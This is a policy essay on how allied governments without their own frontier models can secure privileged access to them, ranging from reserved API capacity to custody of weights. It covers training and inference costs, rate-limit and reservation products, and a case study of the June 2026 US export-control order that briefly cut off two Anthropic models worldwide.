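# Forms of privileged allied access to frontier AI, from API priority to custody of weights

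## What a state gives up when it does not train frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from developers in the United States or China. Governments elsewhere mostly use such models as customers, on terms that a foreign company sets and a foreign government can overrule. A friendly country may hope for better terms, such as reserved capacity, a look at new models before release, a version adapted to its own needs, or even a copy of the model. Privileged access covers all of these. The developer is the company that makes the model, and the supplier state is the country whose laws govern that company, usually the United States. The ally is the country that receives access and does not train frontier models of its own.

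### From a ministry to a data center and back

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text, code and other data through a program that adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights in readable form and enough chips can run the model to get answers, which is called inference.

Suppose an official in an allied country's transport ministry wants a model to look for flaws in the software that runs the country's railway signals. The official types the request into a program on a ministry computer. Up to this point the ministry controls everything, including the machine, the wording, the attached files and the choice of supplier.

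The program then sends the request through an API, the set of commands a customer's software uses to send text to a model and receive the result. The request includes a key, a string of characters that identifies the ministry's account. The developer, or the cloud company that resells its model, checks whether the account is valid, whether the ministry has used up its quota, and whether it can legally serve the ministry. If it refuses the request, the ministry cannot override that decision from its own systems.

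If the request passes, it goes to a data center, which often belongs to neither the ministry nor the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. The developer's filters screen the text and may well block a request that looks like preparation for an attack on a railway. During inference, chips with the weights in memory turn the request into numbers, combine them with the weights and produce the answer a fragment at a time. The developer decides which version of the model does this and how much computing time the job gets. Filters then check the output, the developer or the cloud company may keep a log, and the answer goes back to the ministry.

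The weights stayed in the data center, and the developer remained subject to the supplier state's law.

### The bargain and what it saves

An ally that receives privileged access instead of training its own frontier models has made a bargain, written or unwritten. It may have agreed not to train them, but usually it cannot afford to.

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023, when GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI estimates that Poleg charts up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*. Projections are higher. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expected the leading training run of 2026 to cost $1.1 billion in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027.

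A government that budgeted on these figures would badly underestimate the cost, because they cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material that other models generate. The share is also low at two much smaller Chinese developers, at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. If it again splits the total about evenly between research and serving customers, as it did in 2025, it will spend about $25 billion on research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure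 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Training a frontier model also requires a large cluster of linked chips. Woodward and Rogoyski use 100,000 advanced chips as the standard unit for 2026, which would require $3 billion to $5 billion in capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of grid power. The largest sites are much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the capital spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the servers last only three years, and a country that wants to stay at the frontier cannot run old servers for long. The chips are a bigger obstacle than expensive electricity. Under the same assumptions, power costs around $0.6 billion a year at American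 prices, so paying double, as European industry roughly does, adds about 7% to the annual bill.

The computing capacity needed to train frontier models also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, a state that took two years to build a site matching today's record would open it when the record was about ten times higher. Woodward and Rogoyski note that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build a model as capable as last year's, but it will remain behind the frontier.

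AI hardware is already very unevenly spread. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else, according to customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share depends on what is counted. It has about 18% of the chips but much less of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. Its companies own just over 5% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Ownership matters for allies too, since a data center on an ally's soil may well belong to an American company. Five American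 companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a mid-sized economy acting alone must choose between depending on foreign models and being weaker without them, but that many such countries could escape this choice by pooling computers, data and researchers. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, regards frontier ambitions outside those two countries as a waste of money and, worse, of time, because a government that has funded a national champion will keep waiting for it to deliver. Leicht seems right on the numbers for any single country. A pool is harder to rule out, but it would have to start from that 18%, and Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment than its members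 have planned.

### The five parts of the loss

A state that does not train frontier models loses five things: use of the best models, assurance that this use will continue, freedom to adapt the models, the skills and knowledge that come from building them, and income from the models together with influence over how developers build them. Compensation is how much of this loss a form of access gives back.

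Of the things a state gives up, the use of frontier models is the easiest for access to restore, though people disagree about how much a country needs the best models. Leicht expects small differences in capability to matter. Firms with weaker models will lose business to firms with stronger ones, and national defenders will face attackers who get near-leading models by stealing them, bypassing safeguards or using open-weight models, which anyone may download. Woodward and Rogoyski write that sorting security logs, deciding which patches to apply first and reviewing code do not need a frontier model, but they too treat a trailing model as a minimum rather than an equal substitute. So it matters whether the ally gets the same model as customers in the supplier state, on the same day, in sufficient volume and with the same restrictions.

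A state that does not train frontier models also gives up assurance of access. A country with its own model on its own machines may run short of electricity or money, but no foreign company can cut it off. Leicht describes an escalating series of risks for importers. The seller may raise prices or hold back the full-strength version. It may throttle supply because it wants the chips for something else, such as a training run or customers at home. Or it may cut the importer off. Competition between vendors addresses the price risk reasonably well but helps less with throttling, since countries cannot stockpile inference as they do oil. A cutoff, the withdrawal of access against the ally's wishes, can affect every vendor under the same government. Allies can no longer treat a cutoff as hypothetical, because in June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide.

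Holders of the weights can also change the model. They can train it further on secret documents, teach it a language with few speakers, or stop it from refusing lawful military work. An API customer can only write instructions for the model or buy whatever fine-tuning (further training on new data) the developer sells, within limits the developer sets. A less obvious drawback, according to Abecassis and colleagues, is that the developer's values and design choices carry over into every application that runs on the model.

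The best evidence on skills and knowledge is the breakdown of OpenAI's research budget. If nine-tenths of the computing goes on finding out what works, the finished model is only part of what the money buys. Much of the rest is what the staff have learned, including the many things that failed. Followers may get this knowledge cheaply from publications, rumors and the output of leading models. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this, reasoning that a developer with less to discover should spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Woodward and Rogoyski hold that money alone does not buy the know-how. An ally that sends requests and reads answers gains useful experience with a model without learning how to make one. If access ended and it had to start building its own, it would have no one who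 had done it before.

Income is the easiest loss to quantify. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expense. A leader's margin over its computing bill no longer looks low, although Leicht's description of model-building as a low-margin, winner-takes-all business may well be true for a latecomer. The surplus, to which allied customers contribute, helps to pay for the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski see some protection for allies in this, because developers that depend on foreign revenue have reason to keep serving foreign customers, although a government can override that interest. A state also gives up influence over what a developer trains its models to do, which safeguards it adds and when it releases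 them. A government with the developer on its territory can legislate or apply informal pressure, while an ally mostly has to ask.

So far the ally has been compared with a state that trains frontier models, which is a harsh standard for a country that never could have. Such a country does better to compare access with what else the same money would buy, and an arrangement that restores only use and assurance may then be a very good deal. These losses also do not add up to a single score, because a defense ministry may care most about assurance while a finance ministry looks at the income.

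### Who can end access, how fast, and what is left

The other half of the assessment is revocability, meaning who can end the access, how quickly they can end it, and what still works afterwards.

Several parties can usually end an ally's access to a frontier model. The developer can suspend the account, the cloud company can stop supplying machines, and the supplier state can order either of them to act. Access can also end because an agreement expires. A supplier government with full legal authority to end access still needs someone who can turn the service off, and there may be no such person if the ally has a readable copy of the weights on its own hardware.

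When a developer cuts off an ally, access through a key ends in seconds, while a machine on the ally's premises keeps working for months or years, until a license lapses or parts fail. Notice matters as much as the speed of the cutoff, because a ministry can move its work to another supplier in ninety days but not in an afternoon.

When access ends, an API customer keeps its own software and the answers it has already received, and can switch to an open-weight model if it has prepared to. A country that holds readable weights keeps a working model but receives no successor, and the model falls further behind the frontier every month.

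### Six forms of access

Ordered by how much the ally physically holds, from almost nothing to the model itself, the forms are:

1. Under guaranteed API capacity, the developer reserves a stated amount of inference for the ally, which holds an account and a contract.
2. Under early access for evaluators, the ally's testers examine a model before its release and keep their findings.
3. Under fine-tuning rights, the ally trains a version of the model on its own data, usually on machines the developer controls, and keeps the data but not the resulting weights.
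4. With a classified or defense-tuned variant, the developer prepares a version for secret or military work and runs it on a secured network, sometimes one inside the ally's own government.
5. In an on-premises deployment, the model runs on hardware at the ally's site, usually with the weights locked against the ally.
6. With custody of weights, the ally holds a readable copy, or the keys to one, and has the practical power to run and change the model.

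Early access for evaluators doesn't fit well in this order. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, can learn what a model is able to do and where its safeguards fail before the model is released, while British ministries cannot yet use it for their own work. Early access may therefore improve an ally's understanding of frontier AI more than a very large API contract would, but it does not help the ally run services such as railway signalling. If access is cut off, the testers stop getting new findings but keep the old ones and the skills they gained.

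## Who can withdraw access, and how the United States did so in June 2026

The developer, the cloud company, the supplier state, and a supplier of hardware or software can each end an ally's access to a frontier model. The ally normally has a contract with only one or two of the four.

The developer can suspend an account, retire a model or leave a market. A contract may require it to give notice or refund money, but such contracts usually excuse a developer that withdraws access because its own government has told it to.

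The supplier state acts by giving the companies orders or making requests of them. An order typically requires the developer to get a license before serving the ally, which officials may refuse to grant. A request has no legal force but can achieve much the same. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners that the US government had approved, after the administration asked it to, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Customers would find a request harder to fight, since there is no order for a court to strike down. President Trump has also mentioned the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defense, though Quartz (2026) quotes him as unsure of needing it.

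The cloud operator can suspend the ally's account. It can also stop renting capacity to the developer, which would cut off many other customers too.

A hardware or software supplier matters mainly when the model runs at the ally's own site. It can refuse spare parts, withhold updates or decline to renew a license key. These measures usually work slowly, but if the software must contact its maker to start, the maker can stop it almost at once.

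### The letter of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Its sister model, Mythos 5, lacked some of Fable's safeguards and went only to selected organizations for cybersecurity work. Three days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's guardrails, known as a jailbreak, according to the American broadcaster PBS. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so a cloud operator helped bring about this cutoff without disabling anything itself.

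Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an administration official as saying that officials first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models. At 5:21 p.m. that day in Washington (10:21 p.m. in London), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main clause, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual license before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

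The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not forbid Americans to use the models. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Serving a bank in Ohio could break the order if one engineer on its account was Indian. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as five senators later explained in a letter (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). So it disabled both models for everyone that night, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models kept running.

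The shutdown came a few hours after the letter. Customers got no transition period, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

Accounts differ on how much damage this did. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose tools stopped without warning, but names none of them. The New Statesman (2026) judged the disruption minimal, because Fable had been out for only a few days. That seems more likely, since few organizations can build a critical service on a model in three days, and those that had moved quickly could mostly go back to their previous model. A similar order against a model in use for a year would do far more harm. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research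 firm Gartner called the June order the first case of a government blocking a model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably would not be the last.

### Britain asks for an exemption

The British government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. The reply is known publicly only at second hand. A source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, and The Next Web and others repeated the claim. City AM reported only that the White House was poised to refuse, in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The German broadcaster DW later reported the rejection as fact.

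Britain had about as good a claim to continued access as any ally. By Anthropic's account, AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, pointed out that the most capable models now go into drones, counter-drone systems and cyber defense. The regulation that Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but his order made no distinction between a British hospital and a foreign army.

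An exemption for a whole country would have been hard to apply, because if Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, it could not tell Britons from other foreigners either. But an exemption for named British bodies, such as AISI or the National Health Service, would still have been possible, because Anthropic could have admitted their staff as a group. Two weeks later the Commerce Department granted this kind of exemption to American organizations. City AM reports that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally rather than to single countries, which suggests that they preferred not to rank their allies.

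### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department for talks on June 15, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, attended. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 blocked. The letter also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

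The partners were all based in the United States, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts over 100 companies and federal agencies among them. Before the order, organizations in more than 15 countries had used Mythos to look for flaws in their own code, according to *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*, a Reuters report carried by Michael West Media. Approved American organizations, including their foreign employees, regained access on June 26, while organizations based abroad had to wait.

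On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1 with added safeguards. Bove reports that Anthropic promised in return to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It will also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The US government and Anthropic settled the terms on which allied users regained access.

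The cutoff lasted eighteen days. It would probably have lasted longer if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because Americans would have kept their access and would have had much less reason to complain. Much of the pressure on the administration came from people who had lost access themselves. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from American firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter within two days, and the only customer known to have sued was a company in San Jose. A developer that learns to sort its users by nationality will reduce the disruption to its American customers in the next such dispute, but will also make it easier for a government to cut off only foreigners. Two days after the cutoff ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that Commerce still has the power to try this.

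### The security reason and the replies to it

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave a fuller account. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product first. An official gave Axios another reason, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

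That last argument is the strongest. If a model can find holes in software faster than people can close them, a delay of even a few weeks lets defenders close some of them first. But the delay helps only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere, and Anthropic said they could. According to its statement, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and had turned up a small number of minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

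The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government argued that the ban took a tool away from the people who find and patch flaws. Others doubted the government's motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that abruptly cutting off all foreign use of America's best models undercut the government's own program to sell American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

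The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. In August, the five senators still described the government's original concern as undisclosed. The order took effect long before outsiders could judge whether the danger was real.

### The legal basis, step by step

The Commerce Department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The act lets the department control commodities, software and technology, and defines technology as information, including intangible information, necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. One provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, gives the department power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control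 expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the act. It lets the department inform a company that a particular export needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with the military intelligence services of a country of concern. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. It takes effect on receipt, without the usual proposed rule and public comment period, and the department does not publish it. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

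A third rule extended the order to people inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's home country. Companies with foreign engineers have had to follow this rule for years.

None of this would let the government ban the use of Fable unless sending a request to a model and reading the answer is itself an export, which was the new claim in Lutnick's letter. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have meant to control. The weights fit the law best because they are plainly technology, but API customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The department might instead have meant the answers. Instructions for breaking into a power station could well count as information necessary to use a cyber weapon, but a summary of a planning application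 could not. To ban all answers because a few are dangerous, the government has to show that the developer's filters cannot block the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed. Under the third and broadest reading, any access to the running model is an export, whatever the user asks.

Mayer Brown also points out that if the model itself is the controlled technology, it has to be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item that the department regulates, and Lutnick did not name that item.

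In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on those opinions since. They were still on the department's website on June 30, the day it lifted the controls on Anthropic, so its published guidance contradicted its letter.

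The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by letting the department regulate remote access to items that its export rules cover. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. For now, critics of the June order can cite the bill to argue that Congress would not need to grant a power the department already had. If the bill became law, allies would lose that argument, and the next order of this kind would have a much stronger legal basis.

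### A lawsuit without a ruling

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for attorneys, sued the government in federal court in Washington, in a case that might have settled the question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models and that its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm to its business "existential" and asked the judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control act.

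Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on whether using a model over a network is an export, so the department can make the same claim again.

Legion was an American company with a contract and a clear loss, so few customers could have been better placed to sue. It still took eleven days to file, and the government lifted the order within a week of the filing. An ally that sued to restore its access would face the same delay. A short cutoff would end before a judge could rule, and in a long one the ally would have to manage without the model while the case went on. The license procedure offers an ally little more, because the developer has to be the one to apply. A foreign ministry can only encourage the developer to do so and lobby the officials who decide.

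Members of Congress asked about these gaps but did not close them. Four representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it controls an emerging technology, and who in the administration would decide on restoring access. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. On August 3 the five senators asked the administration for its standards for restricting a model and what notice and appeal affected companies would get. They did not propose a right of appeal for allied users, and asked only what the administration would do to avoid disrupting those users' access.

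### The same order against other forms of access

In June the US government's legal authority over remote use was doubtful, but Anthropic ran the models and could stop them in an evening. If an ally held a copy of the weights, the government would have a stronger legal claim but less practical control. Weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, and the Biden administration had put them on the control list in 2025, before the Trump administration dropped the rule. Yet once a readable copy was running on the ally's own machines, the government could only forbid new copies, updates and technical help, threaten penalties, and depend on the ally to obey.

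A locked machine at an ally's site falls between the two. Lutnick's wording covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it might well have stopped an ally from moving such a machine to another agency or a contractor. It is much less clear whether it would also have made it illegal to keep using a machine already in place. The developer might have disabled the machine anyway, if it could, rather than risk prosecution.

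Reserved API capacity would not have protected an ally, because the order applied to serving foreigners. Any chips a ministry had reserved would have sat idle. A fine-tuned version of Fable on Anthropic's machines would probably have become unavailable along with the original. AISI was slightly better off because it had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and kept its findings, although the order as worded covered its staff like any other foreigners.

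## Guaranteed API capacity and admission to restricted models

A government that asks a developer for "API priority" may want guaranteed capacity or admission to a restricted model. Guaranteed capacity means enough computing power to answer the government's requests even when customers want more than the developer can supply. Admission means permission to use a model that the developer has not released to everyone. A ministry with reserved capacity on a public model could still be denied access to a restricted one, and a bank admitted to the restricted model might find it too busy to use.

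### How developers ration computing power

Developers measure use in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. By default, each customer has rate limits. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists limits on requests per minute, tokens sent to the model (input) and tokens the model writes (output). A customer that exceeds any of them gets an error message and is told how long to wait. The limits apply to a whole organization, so if a government bought everything through one account, its tax office could use up the allowance that its police needed. Staying within the limits does not guarantee service, because Anthropic serves ordinary requests on a best-effort basis and its servers may be overloaded.

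Customers can pay more to send requests to a priority queue. OpenAI calls its queue Fast mode, and its *Priority Processing FAQ* states that availability depends on local law. Microsoft's *Priority processing*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, sets a target of more than 100 tokens a second for GPT-5.5 and more than 50 for GPT-5.4, and requires no long-term commitment. A priority queue helps less as more customers pay to join it, which they are most likely to do in a shortage.

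Reserved throughput is the closest thing to guaranteed capacity that a customer can buy. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which covers models older than GPT-5.6, a customer buys a number of tokens per minute on one exact version of a model for at least 30 days. OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. For newer models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* sells capacity in dollars per minute, available even at peak demand. A customer that reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 worth pays the extra 75 cents at normal rates. Because the reservation is in dollars rather than tokens and OpenAI deducts usage at list price, a price rise would reduce the number of tokens it covers, which matters to a government planning years ahead.

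Anthropic used to sell something similar. According to its *Service tiers*, a customer could commit to a number of tokens per minute on a specific model version for one to twelve months. Anthropic targeted 99.5% uptime, which allows up to 3.6 hours of failure a month. It no longer sells these commitments, and existing ones do not cover the Mythos models or most of the newest Claude models. An ally that wanted reserved capacity on those models would have to negotiate its own terms.

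### What a usable guarantee must specify

The standard products suit a company that can take its business elsewhere. Defense ministries have more experience with suppliers they cannot easily replace. *DSPCR Chapter 13*, British government guidance on defense purchases, tells officials to express their needs as quantities and time limits, and to consider a "sleeping clause" that obliges the supplier to put their orders first once a crisis begins. The government stopped maintaining the guidance in February 2025, when a new procurement law took effect, but the method carries over to inference. An agreement would need to settle five points:

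- **Volume.** The agreement should state input and output tokens per minute, with an extra amount for emergencies. The guidance warns that such extras cost more and that officials may not know how much they need until the crisis comes.
- **Model version.** A reservation on one version keeps the model's behavior stable but ties the ally to an aging model, so the ally needs the right to move its reservation to the successor.
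- **Delay after first release.** The ally needs a maximum number of days between the first customer anywhere getting a model and its own users getting it. On Scale Tier, OpenAI goes no further than saying it may add models if customers are interested.
- **Rank in a shortage.** The developer may have promised more than it can deliver, and may also want the chips for training. The agreement has to settle whether the ally comes before or after other reserved customers, the developer's own research and the US government.
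- **Remedy for breach.** Cloud companies usually compensate for downtime with a credit on the bill, which is of little use to a ministry whose systems have stopped. A better remedy would oblige the developer to pay for equivalent capacity from a competitor.

### The arithmetic of 50,000 agents

Suppose an ally wants to run 50,000 agents at once. An agent is a model that works through a task, such as checking a department's software for flaws, in many steps with little supervision. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, about the minimum speed that OpenAI promises for GPT-5.4, together they write 2.5 million tokens a second. If one accelerator, a chip that runs AI models, produces 500 tokens a second across all its requests, the ally needs 5,000 of them.

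The figure of 500 tokens a second is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 100 tokens a second, the ally would need 25,000 accelerators. Throughput varies with the size of the model, the type of chip, the length of the text and the number of requests the operator can process together. The calculation also assumes that every agent generates text continuously, and it leaves out spare chips and the computation needed to process input.

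OpenAI's prices allow a cost estimate that does not depend on chips. On Scale Tier, one unit of GPT-5.4 costs $300 a day and covers 50,000 tokens a minute, with each output token counted as six. The agents write 150 million tokens a minute, so the ally needs 18,000 units, which cost $5.4 million a day, or nearly $2 billion a year. If the agents read ten tokens for every one they write, reading would add another $9 million a day, before the discount for text already stored by the system. A customer of this size would surely negotiate a lower price.

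Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large training cluster imply a capital cost of $150 million to $250 million for 5,000 advanced chips. At list price, the output alone would bring in that much within four to seven weeks. Either 500 tokens a second is optimistic for a frontier model, or the price includes a large margin, or both. An ally does better to write its guarantee in tokens than in chips, because 5,000 chips might supply far less than it expects. Even 25,000 chips would be only a quarter of Woodward and Rogoyski's standard training cluster for 2026. The industry has ample physical capacity for one ally's needs on this scale, if a developer chooses to supply them.

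### Whether access is scarce

In *Cut Off*, Leicht doubts that developers will choose to guarantee capacity to foreign governments. An extra copy of Microsoft Office cost almost nothing to produce, so Microsoft had good reason to sell to everyone. Each additional user of a frontier model, however, takes up chips that could serve someone else. Leicht describes Anthropic as so short of chips that it was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centers, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Under these conditions, a foreign government's willingness to pay gives it less leverage than software buyers used to have, particularly if serving it also brings legal costs and trouble with Washington.

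Leicht expects each new frontier model to cost more than the last, but accepts the usual reply that AI keeps getting cheaper for a fixed level of capability, so a model as good as Mythos may cost very little next year. Scale Tier prices offer a rough test. The table lists the daily price in dollars of reserving 1,000 tokens a minute, with the oldest model first.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
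| o1 | 32.79 | 131.15 |
| GPT-5 | 3.00 | 24.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.20 | 33.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.00 | 36.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.00 | 90.00 |

(The output price for GPT-5.5 assumes that an output token counts as six, as it does for GPT-5.4.)

Leicht writes that frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive for years. GPT-5 contradicts this, because it was better than o1 and cost less than a fifth as much. Prices have since risen, which fits Leicht's claim. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 at two and a half times the price, and its input costs five times as much as GPT-5's. These are prices rather than costs, and a newer model may need fewer tokens to finish the same job, so the price of a completed task has probably risen less.

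A ministry that summarizes planning applications can rely on last year's capability, which is getting cheaper and should be abundant. A cyber defense agency may need the best model, whose price is rising, but a high price alone does not exclude a rich country. The more serious danger in Leicht's argument is that a shortage forces somebody to choose among customers, and the US government may want a say in that choice. Members of Congress had already considered giving American buyers first refusal on American chips through the proposed GAIN Act, and Leicht expects a similar proposal for tokens. Leicht proposes that allies offer sites and energy for data centers in return for guaranteed access.

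### Getting onto the list

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in early April 2026. It gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a comparable model. According to Leicht, people in allied capitals who read the list of partners found only companies based in the United States.

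British banks were among the first foreign organizations due to receive access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported the plan on April 16, citing Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a larger expansion, with about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The *Financial Times* named 14 of the countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

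Anthropic chose organizations rather than countries, after several weeks of work with industry and the US government. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to distribute a scarce tool if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it works against small allies. An attack on the software that runs a national railway in a country of ten million would affect far fewer than 100 million people, however badly that country needed access.

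The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, puts Australia's wait for Mythos Preview at two months. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class within six to twelve months of the June announcement, possibly without safeguards. A two-month wait would use up a third of the defenders' head start if it lasts six months, or a sixth if it lasts a year.

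OpenAI let in more users but gave them different versions of its cyber model. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* describes one version with strong safeguards for wide use and a more permissive one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for defenders who pass OpenAI's vetting. Government applicants go through the same vetting as companies, but OpenAI gave close allies an early invitation to sign up by briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also had a limited release. A government cannot assume that it will get access to a restricted model because its companies have it. In early July, the European Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still negotiating for Mythos, Axios reported, even though organizations in several EU countries had joined Glasswing a month earlier.

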